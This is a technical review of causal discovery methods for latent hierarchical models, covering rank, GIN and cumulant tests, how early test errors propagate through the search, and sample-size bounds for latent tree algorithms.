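Shah and Peters prove that no useful test of conditional independence is valid for all continuous distributions. Suppose a test of the hypothesis that X and Y are independent given Z rejects with probability at most α for every continuous distribution in which the hypothesis is true. Then it also rejects with probability at most α for every continuous distribution in which the hypothesis is false. The theorem holds at every sample size, even if all the variables are bounded. It requires a continuous Z, because if Z took only two values, the analyst could test whether X and Y are independent separately at each value of Z.

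The theorem does not apply to the GIN test, whose null hypothesis is that ωᵀY and Z are unconditionally independent. Shah and Peters stress this contrast. For unconditional independence, shuffling the observations controls the false positive rate of any test, and some tests also have power. The weights in a GIN test are estimated, so this control is only approximate, but that is a separate and milder problem.

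GIN's conclusions about conditional independence, such as that R1 separates X4 from X1 and X10, depend on the assumption that the model is linear with independent noise terms. This assumption excludes most of the distributions for which the theorem requires a test to be valid. Restricting the distributions is also what allows ordinary partial correlations to test conditional independence in Gaussian data. If the relationships are not linear, a perfectly calibrated HSIC test can still support a wrong graph. Even for unconditional independence, no test is powerful against every alternative, and Shah and Peters note that uniform power is possible only for restricted classes of dependence.

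### Results on simulated hierarchies

Huang and colleagues compared their rank algorithm with the 2020 version of GIN on data with either Gaussian or uniform noise. The table shows the average share of clusters in the measured layer that GIN recovered.

| Graph | Noise | N = 2,000 | N = 5,000 | N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trees | Gaussian | 13% | 23% | 50% |
| Trees | Uniform | 79% | 99% | 95% |
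| Every latent variable has measured children | Gaussian | 30% | 70% | 70% |
| Every latent variable has measured children | Uniform | 87% | 100% | 100% |
| General hierarchies | Gaussian | 35% | 40% | 44% |
| General hierarchies | Uniform | 45% | 46% | 52% |

The uniform noise also had a smaller variance on average. But the rank algorithm's scores changed by at most four percentage points between the two noise settings, so the shape of the noise probably explains most of GIN's improvement. The scores on general hierarchies are low because the 2020 method requires every latent variable to have measured children.

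GIN probably recovered some structure even from Gaussian data because it was indirectly testing rank. When a group is not a cluster, no weighted combination of its variables is uncorrelated with all the other variables. The software then uses the closest weights it can find, and HSIC can detect the correlation that remains.

Xie and colleagues tested their own algorithm, LaHiCaSl (Latent Hierarchical Causal Structure Learning), on four hierarchies with 50 random datasets per sample size. The next table gives the share of runs in which the graph had at least one wrong latent variable or direction.

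| Hierarchy | N = 3,000 | N = 5,000 | N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 5 | 14% | 6% | 0% |
| Case 6 | 26% | 12% | 6% |
| Case 7 | 16% | 14% | 4% |
| Case 8 | 44% | 28% | 16% |

These results are good on a strict measure, but the conditions were favourable. Coefficients were between 0.5 and 2 in absolute value, and each noise term was the square of an exponential variable, which has a skewness of 6.6, compared with 2 for an exponential variable and 0 for a Gaussian one. In the failed runs at 3,000 observations, the count of latent variables was off by two to four on average, depending on the hierarchy.

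The results reflect both GIN and rank tests. Because higher-order statistics need larger samples, Xie and colleagues replaced GIN tests with rank tests wherever the two would give the same answer with unlimited data. Rank tests therefore handle most of the search for clusters. GIN is still needed to find directions, and when too few variables are left for a rank test.

On real surveys, LaHiCaSl's output could be compared only with models that earlier researchers had proposed. From 32 variables measured on 599 teachers, it found ten latent variables, merging two of the eleven that the variables were meant to measure. This analysis assumed that each cluster has a single latent parent and used a significance level of 0.00001. The analyses of two smaller datasets used 0.001 and 0.01, and their output matched the proposed models. It is hard to know what level a new user should choose, because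 these differ by up to a factor of a thousand.

Low power can also make an algorithm look more accurate than it is. In simulations for the cumulant paper, one graph had a single latent variable and edges between its measured children, which the basic form of LaHiCaSl does not allow for. The algorithm still found the correct single cluster in 59 of 100 runs with 1,000 observations. With 16,000 observations it did so in only 7 runs, because the tests then had enough data to detect the dependence those edges produce.

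### Tests based on higher-order cumulants

Cumulants extend variances and covariances to products of three or more variables. Each cumulant of a sum of independent terms is the sum of the terms' cumulants, and for Gaussian variables all cumulants above the second order are zero. A higher-order cumulant that involves two different measured variables therefore depends only on the non-Gaussian sources they share.

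Suppose X1 = ε + e1 and X2 = aε + e2, where ε is a latent variable and e1 and e2 are independent noise. The usual regression coefficient, Cov(X1, X2)/Var(X1), is closer to zero than a, because e1 adds to the variance of X1. But the fourth-order cumulant of (X2, X2, X1, X1) is a²κ, and that of (X2, X1, X1, X1) is aκ, where κ is the fourth cumulant of ε, so their ratio is exactly a. The cumulant paper uses this ratio to remove a latent variable's influence using one measured child, whereas GIN would need a third variable to find the weight. If ε is nearly Gaussian, though, κ is close to zero and the estimated ratio is unstable.

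In *Conditional Independent Test in the Presence of Measurement Error*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues test whether two hidden variables are independent given a third when each has only one measurement with Gaussian noise. Noise in the third measurement inflates its variance, so the covariance matrix no longer has rank 1 under conditional independence. Gaussian noise does not affect fourth-order cumulants, so a matrix of these cumulants does have rank 1. They test this rank with Robin and Smith's statistic.

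Their theorem also covers larger conditioning sets, but it can fail for them. Let W cause both U and V, let U and V both cause T, and let every coefficient and every fourth cumulant equal 1. W and T are independent given U and V, so the matrix should have rank 2. But its rows are (4, 1, 1), (5, 2, 1) and (5, 1, 2), and its determinant is 2, so its rank is 3. The theorem fails here because the method squares the effects of each source, and the square of a sum contains a cross term that neither U nor V accounts for.

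Cumulant methods also need a lot of data. The cumulant paper reports how often its algorithm recovered the whole structure of one small graph, with HSIC tests at the 5% level and the other settings unchanged.

| N | 50 | 100 | 200 | 400 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully correct runs out of 100 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 11 | 12 | 34 | 38 | 66 | 74 |

The noise was log-normal with a skewness of about 3.7, and the coefficients between latent variables were above 1. Trying five significance levels and three values of another threshold raised the best result to 6 runs at 50 observations and 19 at 400. At 50 observations the best significance level was 30%, which suggests that missed dependence was the main problem. These figures are optimistic because the settings were chosen after seeing the results.

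### Choosing between ranks, independence and cumulants

Rank tests should be the default for finding clusters because they need the least data and do not require non-Gaussian variables. An analyst who also wants causal directions can add GIN tests after finding the clusters, as LaHiCaSl largely does. GIN also helps when a latent variable has only three neighbours, which is too few for a rank test.

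Before relying on GIN, the analyst should check that the latent variables are not Gaussian. One way is to average the product of three centred variables from the same cluster, because their separate noise terms average out. Skew in the measured variables is not enough, since it could come from that noise. For X1, X2 and X3 with exponential noise, the average product would be about 0.19, which 500 observations can distinguish from zero. A value near zero could also mean that the latent variable is symmetric but not Gaussian, so the next step is to check fourth-order cumulants.

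Cumulants suit problems that the other two methods cannot handle, such as latent variables with a single measured child or measurements with Gaussian error. They are a reasonable choice when there are many thousands of observations and the sources are strongly non-Gaussian. With a few hundred observations, it is usually better to report the clusters and leave the edges between latent variables undirected.

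## How an early mistake changes later decisions

The search by Huang and colleagues sets up each round of tests using the answers from earlier rounds. One wrong answer can therefore lead to further wrong decisions, even if every later test gives the right answer for its own matrix. These inherited errors disappear once the earlier tests are right, but fixing fresh errors, which come from noise in a test's own data, requires more data or a better test at the point where they occur.

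The theorems behind such algorithms assume that neither kind of error occurs. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026), a survey of methods that build graphs from tests, lists correct statistical decisions and faithfulness among the methods' standard assumptions.

### Where the procedure stores and reuses answers

The first phase searches upward for clusters and records the groups of active variables that test as rank-deficient. After testing all the groups, it merges the recorded groups that overlap and replaces them with their new latent parents. Before a batch of tests, it can also expand latent variables found earlier into their children, so a variable can join an existing cluster late.

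The procedure takes the surrogates for a latent variable from the graph it has estimated so far. The theorem that justifies using surrogates requires the latent variable to separate them from all other measured variables in the true graph. If an earlier cluster is wrong, surrogates taken from it may not meet this requirement.

The second phase refines the clusters. It works down from the top of the estimated graph, removing a latent variable and its parents. It then repeats the cluster search on that variable's children, siblings and grandparents.

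The third phase refines the edges by connecting each latent variable and its children to one another, then using rank tests to delete unnecessary edges. To check for an edge between L1 and L2 in the running example, it tests {L1, L3} against {L2, R2}, where L3 and R2 represent R1, one on each side. The rank is 1 because R1 separates the two groups, so the procedure deletes the edge. A direct edge would raise the rank to 2, so a test with too little power can delete a real edge. The phase then looks for common effects by adding a third variable to each side of a rank-deficient matrix and checking whether the rank rises both times. Finally, it uses standard rules to infer more edge directions from those it has found.

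| Phase | Stored result | Later use |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters | Groups judged rank-deficient | The procedure merges them with every group they overlap |
| Clusters | New latent variables | They replace their children in the active set |
| Clusters | Measured descendants of each latent variable | They serve as surrogates in later tests |
| Refining clusters | Estimated graph | It determines which variables to cluster again |
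| Refining edges | Children of each latent variable | They represent it in tests for edges |
| Refining edges | Groups that led to a deleted edge | They are the starting point for finding common effects |

Later methods reuse results in a similar way. The RLCD search in *How Causality Bridges the Semantic Gap* adds each set of latent variables to the variables in its next tests as soon as it finds that set. *Hessian Rank Constraint for Learning Structure of Nonlinear Latent Variable Models* (2026) replaces covariances with second derivatives to allow for nonlinear relationships. Its theorem about the connections between latent variables assumes that the first stage has identified the clusters correctly.

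### What the refinement phase repairs

Even with perfect tests, the first phase can create false clusters because of its search order. Huang and colleagues give an example with a chain of three latent variables, each of which has one measured child. A pair of latent variables with several measured children is at each end of the chain. The three measured variables in the middle have rank 2 against all the others, because the two outer members of the chain separate them from both ends. The procedure therefore puts them under two latent parents, although each has its own single parent. If it had already identified the pair at one end, it would have found that this pair and the nearest measured variable have rank 1 against the rest, and it would have continued correctly.

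A bond set is a group of measured variables for which the latent variables separating it from the other measured variables also separate some of those others from one another. If none of the clusters from the first phase is a bond set, all the latent variables are provably correct. Clustering again with the siblings and grandparents provably corrects the clusters that are bond sets.

Both proofs rely on correct tests. In the first proof, a false cluster cannot contain all the pure children of one of the latent parents involved, because the search would have found those children earlier. If a test was wrong, the search may have missed them. According to the supplement by Huang and colleagues, the first phase ignores any conflicts it meets and leaves them to the refinement phase. As the running example shows, that phase is not guaranteed to resolve conflicts caused by noise.

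### A false merge within a branch

Suppose the first round wrongly accepts rank 1 for {X1, X4}. The true rank against the other 16 variables is 2, because both L1 and L2 are needed to separate the pair from them. The procedure has also recorded the true pairs among X1, X2 and X3 and among X4, X5 and X6. The false pair overlaps both sets, so the merge puts X1 to X6 under a single latent variable, M.

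The rest of the cluster search is consistent with M. R1 alone separates X1 to X6 from the other 12 variables, so the matrix between them has rank 1, as it would for a real cluster of six. In the second round, {M, L3} has rank 1 against L4, L5 and L6, and each pair among L4, L5 and L6 also has rank 1 against the rest. The procedure therefore puts M and L3 under one parent and L4, L5 and L6 under another. Both groupings are correct for the variables it has, but L1 and L2 are no longer separate variables.

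The refinement phase re-examines M by removing it and its parent, then repeating the search on X1 to X6, L3 and R2 (the parent of L4, L5 and L6). X1 to X6 are a bond set, because R1 also separates X7 to X9 from X10 to X18. With correct tests, the phase would split M into L1 and L2. But when it tests {X1, X4} against the rest, it uses X7 to X9 as surrogates for L3 and X10 to X18 for R2. This produces the same 2 by 16 matrix as in the first round, calculated from the same data, so the test gives the same wrong answer. This happens whenever the estimated graph is a tree, because the neighbours of the removed variables then lead to all the measured ones.

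The merge can also cause an error in the edge phase. To show that no edge connects M and L3, the procedure needs two other neighbours of R1, one for each side of the matrix. Before the merge, the test for L1 and L3 could use L2 and R2. Now only R2 is left, so the procedure cannot rule out an edge between M and L3 and may report one. A larger sample for the edge tests alone would not prevent this inherited error.

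### A false merge across branches

A false pair such as {X1, X10} does more damage because merging then puts X1, X2, X3, X10, X11 and X12 under one latent variable, which replaces both L1 and L4. These six variables belong to different branches, and separating them from the other 12 measured variables requires two latent variables, R1 and R2. The matrix between the two groups therefore has rank 2, although a single parent would imply rank 1.

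In the second round, {L2, L3} and {L5, L6} each have rank 1 against the remaining variables, so the procedure finds both pairs. The false variable combined with any of these four has rank 2, so it joins neither pair. Each upper cluster therefore lacks a member, even though every test in this round was correct. The procedure still has to connect the false variable to something, but every possible position implies the wrong rank for the variable's children.

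The analyst could detect the mistake by testing whether the false variable's six children have rank 1 against the rest. This test uses the same matrix that shows whether L1 and L4 have different parents, and it needs almost 3,800 observations. The false merge is likely only with a few hundred observations, so the test would usually miss it.

### A missed cluster

Missed deficiencies are less harmful at first because the tests within a cluster overlap. If the procedure misses {X2, X3} but finds {X1, X2} and {X1, X3}, it still merges all three variables. If it finds only {X2, X3}, X1 stays active. In the next round, X1 and the parent of X2 and X3 have rank 1 against the remaining variables, because L1 separates them from those variables. The procedure may therefore give X1 and that parent a common parent, which leaves an extra latent variable in the middle of the cluster.

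The procedure misses the cluster completely only if it rejects all three pairs. With independent tests at the 5% level, this would happen about once in 8,000 samples. It becomes much more likely when the actual error rate is above 5%, as with data that are recorded in answer categories or have heavy tails.

In that case, X1, X2 and X3 stay in the active set, and later tests include them again. In one search order the pseudocode allows, the procedure puts L2, L3 and R2 under a common parent and then finds no more groups at rank 1. It moves on to groups of three with rank at most 2, and replaces the parent with its children to have enough variables. The group {X1, X2, X3} has rank 1 against L2, L3 and R2. If the new test detects this, the procedure adds L1 after all.

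If the test rejects rank 1 again, it will almost certainly accept rank 2, since a rank test rarely rejects when the true rank is below the one tested. The procedure then gives the three variables two latent parents. Other groups also have rank 2, such as {X1, X2, L2}, which L1 and R1 separate from X3, L3 and R2. Because these groups overlap, the procedure can put X1, X2, X3, L2, L3 and R2 under the same two parents, although L1 is the parent of X1, X2 and X3, and R1 is the parent of L2, L3 and R2.

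A missed cluster is tested again on a different matrix, but a false merge in a tree is only rechecked by repeating the test that produced it.

### Counting the tests

At the 5% level, the first round misses an average of 0.9 of the 18 truly deficient pairs. If each test has 98% power, the round also wrongly accepts an average of 2.7 of the other 135 pairs. False acceptances outnumber misses even with such high power because far more pairs are non-deficient than deficient.

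These averages hold even though the tests share variables and are not independent. Dependence only concentrates the errors in fewer samples. If the tests were independent, at least one false pair would appear in 93% of samples. Any two clusters of three variables have nine pairs between them, and the procedure merges the clusters if it accepts even one of those pairs.

Power in the running example depends on the sample size. The next table gives the approximate average number of false pairs at the 5% level, based on the noncentral chi-square distribution. The second round tests 15 pairs of latent variables, nine of which have one variable in each branch. The second-round column assumes that the first round found the right clusters, so it includes only errors made in the second round.

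| N | First round, out of 135 | Second round, out of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 43 | 8.4 |
| 500 | 0.9 | 8.0 |
| 2,000 | almost 0 | 5.2 |
| 5,000 | almost 0 | 0.6 |
| 10,000 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

With 200 observations, the first round would usually merge most of the clusters, and these mistakes would determine the rest of the graph. With 2,000 observations, the first round almost never makes a false merge, but the second round still accepts more than half of the false pairs. Accepting one false pair is enough to put all six lower latent variables under a single parent.

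Larger graphs require more tests. According to the supplement by Huang and colleagues, the running time grows at most in proportion to the number of levels times the number of groups of two to l + 1 members, where l is the largest number of latent variables that share a cluster. With 18 measured variables, there are 153 such groups when l is 1 and 969 when l is 2.

### Two ways to combine overlapping pairs

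Merging overlapping pairs is harmless when the tests are correct, and the method has a theoretical justification. In *Score-based Greedy Search for Structure Identification of Partially Observed Causal Models* (2025), Dong, Ng and colleagues also group overlapping sets as part of a proof.

A lemma in *Differentiable Causal Discovery For Latent Hierarchical Causal Models* (Prashant, Ng and colleagues, 2024) suggests a stricter rule. In the paper's setting, a set of measured variables shares a single parent if and only if every subset has rank 1 against the remaining variables. An algorithm that tested each subset separately would merge L1 and L2 only if it wrongly accepted all nine pairs that connect them, as well as the larger groups.

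The two rules give the same clusters in the running example when every test is correct. When tests are noisy, the stricter rule breaks up a true cluster if even one deficiency in it is missed. The six true clusters contain 18 pairs and six groups of three, so tests at the 5% level would wrongly reject deficiency in 1.2 of these 24 groups on average. Merging overlapping pairs still recovers a cluster after a single missed deficiency, but a single false deficiency can join two true clusters.

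### Why multiple-testing corrections make this worse

Researchers who run many tests usually make each one stricter. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which limits the chance of rejecting any true null hypothesis. In a rank test, rejecting a true null hypothesis means missing a rank deficiency. The correction therefore reduces missed deficiencies, which the merging step often repairs, but increases false deficiencies, which the merging step amplifies.

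In the first round of the running example, the Bonferroni correction lowers the significance level from 5% to 0.033%, which raises the critical value from 25 to about 41. With 500 observations, the average number of missed pairs falls from 0.9 to 0.006, but the average number of false pairs rises from about one to more than 20. Methods that control the false discovery rate, the expected share of rejections that are wrong, have the same problem. A rejection here is the decision that two variables do not form a cluster, so these methods do not limit the share of accepted pairs that are false.

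Raising the significance level, as *Causal Discovery for Linear DAGs with Dependent Latent Variables via Higher-order Cumulants* does for independence tests in small samples, has the opposite effect. To limit false deficiencies directly, the analyst would have to bound the chance of accepting a matrix of higher rank as deficient, which is possible only for canonical correlations above some minimum size. In the running example, testing at the 5% level with about 700 observations brings the expected number of false pairs in the first round below 0.05.

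### Separating fresh errors from inherited ones

In *From Guess2Graph*, Hiremath, Janzing and colleagues (2025) study how errors accumulate in the PC algorithm, which removes edges between measured variables one at a time. They write the probability of recovering every edge correctly as a product, where each factor is the probability that one decision is right given that all earlier decisions were right. Because every factor assumes no earlier mistakes, the product does not include inherited errors. Similarly, the probability of recovering a latent hierarchy perfectly is the probability that the first round is right, times the probability that the second is right given a correct first round, and so on.

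The average number of mistakes in an imperfect graph is harder to predict because it depends on what the algorithm does after an error. In PC, wrongly keeping an edge gives later tests more variables to condition on, and wrongly removing one gives them fewer. Similarly, in the search for latent hierarchies, a missed cluster leaves extra variables in the active set, and a false merge leaves one latent variable too few.

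These effects also make it difficult to prove that improving one step of an algorithm improves its final graph. Hiremath and colleagues order PC's tests using guesses from an expert who is right more often than not. They prove that, from the same starting graph, each iteration does at least as well on average as it would without the guesses. They could not extend this result to PC's final output, because removing a false edge early can make other false edges harder to remove later. They do prove it for a redesigned version that processes all the edges in a single pass.

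### Results on simulated hierarchies

Huang and colleagues report three measures of their full procedure's accuracy on simulated data. The first is the share of true clusters of measured variables that the output contains, and the second is the same share for all clusters, including those of latent variables. In both, a single misplaced variable makes a cluster count as wrong. The third is the share of wrong entries in the adjacency matrix, a table of which variables have edges between them. Because latent variables have no names, the researchers match the estimated ones to the true ones in whichever way gives the fewest wrong entries. The table gives the averages for Gaussian noise.

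| Graph | N | Measured-level clusters | All clusters | Wrong matrix entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trees | 2,000 | 89% | 79% | 2% |
| Trees | 5,000 | 100% | 83% | 2% |
| Trees | 10,000 | 100% | 89% | 1% |
| Every latent variable has measured children | 2,000 | 92% | 92% | 2% |
| Every latent variable has measured children | 5,000 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Every latent variable has measured children | 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
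| General hierarchies | 2,000 | 70% | 60% | 11% |
| General hierarchies | 5,000 | 83% | 69% | 10% |
| General hierarchies | 10,000 | 86% | 73% | 10% |

The procedure did better than the three comparison methods, including GIN. On trees with 2,000 observations, the best of those three was FOFC, which uses tetrads and recovered 38% of the measured-level clusters.

The low figures in the last column are weak evidence of accuracy, because most pairs of variables have no edge. The tree in the supplement has 24 measured variables, 11 latent ones and 34 edges. The measure covers 649 matrix entries. If the matrix records each edge in both directions, an output with no edges would be wrong in only 10% of them. Chow-Liu Recursive Grouping (CLRG) scored 10% on trees with 5,000 observations but recovered no clusters.

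The tree results let us distinguish the two kinds of error. With 5,000 and 10,000 observations, the procedure recovered every measured-level cluster in every run, so all the surrogates for the lowest latent variables were correct. The remaining mistakes must have started higher up, although one upper error could still have caused another, for example by giving the top latent variable the wrong children.

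The overall averages understate how common these upper errors are, because eight of the tree's 11 clusters contain measured variables and only three contain latent ones. If the procedure found all eight measured clusters, an overall rate of 83% means that it found about 1.1 of the three upper clusters on average, and 89% means about 1.8. The figure for 2,000 observations is about 1.6, so recovery of the upper level does not improve steadily over this range. These estimates are rough because they assume that every run used this tree, and the reported standard deviation of 16 percentage points at 5,000 observations is larger than this tree could produce over many runs.

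With 2,000 observations, the running example also has almost no false merges in the first round and many in the second. The cause may be different in the simulations, where most edges are strong and a latent variable can be almost identical to its parent.

In general hierarchies, the procedure fails to recover 14% of the measured-level clusters even with 10,000 observations. An error at a higher level can therefore be new or result from an earlier mistake at the measured level, and the averages do not separate the two. A simulation could separate them by running the search twice on each dataset, once in full and once starting from the true measured-level clusters. Higher-level errors that occur only in the full run result from mistakes at the measured level, and those that remain in the second run arose higher up.

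## How error grows with the depth of the hierarchy

A deeper hierarchy puts more edges between the measured variables, which weakens their correlations. Errors could also build up if an algorithm calculates quantities for each layer from estimates for the layer below. For latent trees, where a single path connects any two variables, theorems give explicit sample sizes and make it possible to separate the two effects. Most of these theorems concern algorithms that use distances instead of ranks.

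### Information distance

For two Gaussian variables with correlation ρ, Choi, Tan and colleagues (2010), in *Learning Latent Tree Graphical Models*, define the information distance as

d = −log|ρ|.

A perfect correlation gives an information distance of zero, and weaker correlations give larger distances. Correlations multiply along a path in a tree, so the distances add. In the running example, every edge has a correlation of 0.5, so its length is log 2, or about 0.69.

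Taking the logarithm also magnifies the noise in weak correlations. The sampling error of a weak correlation is about 1/√N regardless of its size, so the relative error grows as the correlation shrinks. The standard error of an estimated distance d is therefore about e^d/√N, and the number of samples needed for a given accuracy grows as e^(2d).

| Pair | Edges | Correlation | Distance | Standard error at N = 2,000 |
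|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1, X2 | 2 | 0.25 | 1.39 | 0.08 |
| X1, X4 | 4 | 0.0625 | 2.77 | 0.36 |
| X1, X10 | 5 | 0.03125 | 3.47 | 0.71 |

With 2,000 observations, the typical error in the distance from X1 to X10 is as long as a whole edge.

### Recursive grouping

Choi and colleagues use these distances in an algorithm called recursive grouping. For each pair of active variables i and j and every other active variable k, it calculates

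Φ(i, j; k) = d(i, k) − d(j, k).

If i and j are leaves with the same parent, every path from either of them to another variable k passes through that parent, so Φ is the same for all k. For X1 and X2, Φ is always zero. X1 and X4 are not siblings, because their Φ is −1.39 when k is X2, 1.39 when k is X5 and zero when k is X7. The model also allows measured variables inside the tree, so a measured variable j can be the parent of a leaf i. This is the case if Φ equals d(i, j) for every k.

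The algorithm gives each group of siblings a new latent parent h, unless the group already contains a measured parent. It then needs the distances from h to everything else. If i and j are children of h, then

d(i, h) = ½ [d(i, j) + Φ(i, j; k)].

For X1 this gives ½ (1.39 + 0) = 0.69, the length of its edge to L1. To get the distance between two new latent variables, the algorithm subtracts the edges below them from a distance it already has:

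d(L1, L2) = d(X1, X4) − d(X1, L1) − d(X4, L2) = 2.77 − 0.69 − 0.69 = 1.39.

The new parents replace their children, and the procedure repeats. In the running example, the second iteration groups L1 to L3 under R1 and L4 to L6 under R2, and the algorithm then joins R1 to R2.

With estimated distances, Φ is never exactly constant. The practical version treats i and j as siblings if the largest and smallest values of Φ differ by less than a threshold. It excludes very long distances and averages over all available choices of i, j and k when calculating distances to a new latent variable.

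### Where the factor of 9/2 comes from

Zhang and Tan (2021), in *Robustifying Algorithms of Learning Latent Trees with Vector Variables*, worked out how accurate the estimates in one layer must be to guarantee a given accuracy in the next. Suppose the estimate of d(L1, L2) must be within ε of the truth. It combines three terms, so it is enough for each to be within ε/3. Two of these terms, the edge lengths d(X1, L1) and d(X4, L2), are also estimates, each half of a sum or difference of three distances. Such an edge length is within ε/3 if each of its three distances is within 2ε/9. The distances in the lower layer must therefore be 9/2 times as accurate as those in the upper one.

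Errors shrink as 1/√N, so 9/2 times the accuracy takes (9/2)², or about 20, times the data. For single variables with variance 1, Zhang and Tan's sufficient sample size is proportional, up to logarithmic factors, to

(e^(2ρmax) / ρmin²) × (9/2)^(2L) × log(m³/η),

where ρmax and ρmin are the largest and smallest information distances in the tree (not correlations), L is the number of iterations, m is the number of measured variables and η is the allowed probability of a wrong tree. The explicit version in their appendix has the exponent 2L − 2, because the first iteration uses measured distances only. By that version the recursion multiplies the required sample by 20 with two iterations and by about 168,000 with five.

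This is an upper bound on the amount of data needed, so less might also be enough. Zhang and Tan write that their analyses may not be the best possible for these algorithms and suggest that studying more carefully how errors propagate could improve the exponential factor.

The running example shows how much room there is. Let e be the largest error in any measured distance. An estimated edge from X1 to L1 is then off by at most 1.5e, and d(L1, L2) by at most e + 1.5e + 1.5e = 4e, so 4 could replace 9/2. More importantly, the errors do not have to compound. To decide whether L1 and L2 are siblings, the second iteration compares Φ for L3 with Φ for L4:

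[d(L1, L3) − d(L2, L3)] − [d(L1, L4) − d(L2, L4)].

Each of these four estimates is an average of measured distances minus the estimated edges below its two latent variables. The estimated edges below L1 are subtracted in both d(L1, L3) and d(L1, L4), which enter the combination with opposite signs, so they cancel. The estimated edges below L2, L3 and L4 cancel in the same way. This leaves a combination of four averages of measured distances, which is off by at most 4e.

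In every later iteration, the estimated distance between two latent variables is still an average of measured distances minus one correction for each end. Each correction depends only on measured distances and is off by at most 1.5e. As long as the earlier groupings are right, the estimated distances between latent variables are off by at most 4e at any height in the tree. With all the distances and suitable thresholds, the algorithm makes every grouping correctly if e is less than a sixth of the shortest edge. The exponential factor therefore comes from the proof, which treats each layer's errors as new, rather than from the algorithm.

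A wrong grouping changes which distances the algorithm averages in every later iteration. The bounds avoid this problem by requiring enough data that no grouping is likely to be wrong.

### The cost of long distances

Even without the factor for recursion, the sample size depends on e^(2ρmax). One more layer usually adds two edges to the longest route. If every edge has correlation r, the extra layer multiplies e^(2ρmax) by 1/r⁴, which is 16 when r is 0.5, 4.2 when r is 0.7 and 1.5 when r is 0.9.

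Zhang and Tan also prove a lower bound on the sample size that any algorithm needs. For single variables, they consider all latent trees with a given number of measured variables and a given largest distance, ρmax. An algorithm that reliably recovers all of these trees needs a sample that grows at least as fast as e^(2ρmax/3). With ρmax held fixed, the sample must also grow with the logarithm of the number of measured variables.

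The lower bound concerns the hardest trees in the class, so a particular tree with the same largest distance may be much easier to recover. The gap between the bounds is also wide, because the factor in the upper bound is the cube of the factor in the lower bound. In the running example, these factors are 1,024 and 10. With only 18 measured variables, the explicit form of the lower bound comes to less than one observation, so it is of no use for a problem this small.

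### Starting from a tree of measured variables

Choi and colleagues' other algorithm, Chow-Liu recursive grouping, first connects the measured variables in the tree with the smallest total information distance. For Gaussian data, this is the Chow-Liu tree, the best approximation by a tree without latent variables.

Each latent variable has a closest measured variable, which Choi and colleagues call its surrogate. With exact distances, the Chow-Liu tree is the true tree with every latent variable merged into its surrogate. To undo the merging, the algorithm visits each measured variable that has several neighbours in the Chow-Liu tree. It replaces that variable and its neighbours with the result of running recursive grouping on them alone, so each run is short even if the whole tree is deep.

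Neighbor joining, a standard method for reconstructing evolutionary trees, also works upward from distances, repeatedly joining the two variables that appear to be closest neighbours in the true tree. Zhang and Tan use a result by Kevin Atteson, which guarantees the correct tree, for binary trees only, if every measured distance is accurate to within half the length of the shortest edge. This condition does not explicitly include the number of layers, but long distances are hard to estimate that accurately. A simple calculation for the running example shows that about 125,000 observations are needed to get every distance within half an edge with 95% probability. The rank test on two pairs for the upper decision needs 7,540, because it does not require each distance to be accurate individually.

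The next table gives Zhang and Tan's upper bounds for four kinds of tree. D is the diameter, the number of edges on the longest path. Every entry also has the factor e^(2ρmax) for single variables.

| Tree | Recursive grouping | With a Chow-Liu start | Neighbor joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two binary trees joined at their roots | (9/2)^D | (9/2)^(D/2) | D |
| Hidden Markov model | (9/2)^D | log D | log D |
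| Full tree with three or more children per node | (9/2)^D | D | Does not apply |
| Two latent variables with many measured children | log of the number of children | log of the number of children | Does not apply |

A hidden Markov model is a chain of latent variables, each with its own measured child. In this model, starting from the Chow-Liu tree replaces a bound that is exponential in the diameter with a logarithmic one, because each local run needs only one iteration. In the joined binary trees, starting this way only halves the exponent.

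The logarithm is misleading if the chain gets longer while its edges stay the same, because the largest distance then grows in proportion to D and the factor e^(2ρmax) grows exponentially in D. The table is therefore consistent with a result by Lacey and Chang, cited by Choi and colleagues, that neighbor joining fails on such chains even when the sample grows as any fixed power of the number of measured variables.

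The bound for the Chow-Liu version also requires each latent variable to be clearly closer to one measured variable than to any other. The sample size needed grows as the inverse square of the smallest such gap in distance. In the running example, L1 is equally close to X1, X2 and X3, so the gap is zero and the theorem gives no finite sample size. The algorithm may still succeed in such cases, as it did in the experiment below, where the latent variables at the ends of the chain are each equally close to two measured ones.

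### Simulated trees

Zhang and Tan simulated a hidden Markov model with a diameter of 80, in which each node was a group of three variables. Every edge had a distance of 0.24, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.92 for a group of three. They corrupted some values and used versions of the algorithms that discard the largest products when estimating a covariance. In theory, these versions tolerate a number of corrupted values close to the square root of the number of clean ones.

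They measured error by the Robinson-Foulds distance, the number of edges one must contract or add to turn the estimated tree into the true one. The averages below follow from the standard deviations they report for corruptions of constant size.

| Algorithm | N = 500 | N = 2,000 | N = 5,000 | N = 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chow-Liu recursive grouping | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Spectral neighbor joining | 87 | almost 0 | 0 | 0 |
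| Recursive grouping | 104 | 80 | 74 | 28 |
| Neighbor joining | 130 | 113 | 100 | 47 |

The bounds predict this ranking poorly. Spectral neighbor joining, which uses the singular values of a matrix of estimated similarities to choose what to merge, has the bound with the worst dependence on ρmax of the four, yet it recovered the chain with 5,000 observations. Ordinary neighbor joining has a much better bound but was still far off at 20,000. The largest distance in this chain is 19.2, so for groups of three variables the factor in the bounds is e^(2 × 19.2/3), or about 360,000. Chow-Liu recursive grouping needed fewer than 2,000 observations because it does not rely on the correlation between the two ends of the chain. That correlation is about 0.0017, and detecting it would take almost 3 million observations.

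Which method does best also depends on the parameters. Neighbor joining did best on two joined binary trees with a diameter of 11 and edges of length 1, but Zhang and Tan point out that the spectral version had done better in earlier simulations with much stronger edges.

Choi and colleagues ran a similar comparison with about 80 measured variables, no corruption and edge correlations between 0.2 and 0.8. With 1,000 observations, recursive grouping recovered a tree with two latent variables in all 200 runs. On a hidden Markov model, it did much better when it started from a Chow-Liu tree. A tree with two layers of latent variables below a measured root was the hardest to recover exactly with any of the methods, even though it has only 25 latent variables, compared with 78 in the hidden Markov model. Adding latent layers above the bottom one seems to make recovery harder than adding latent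 variables does.

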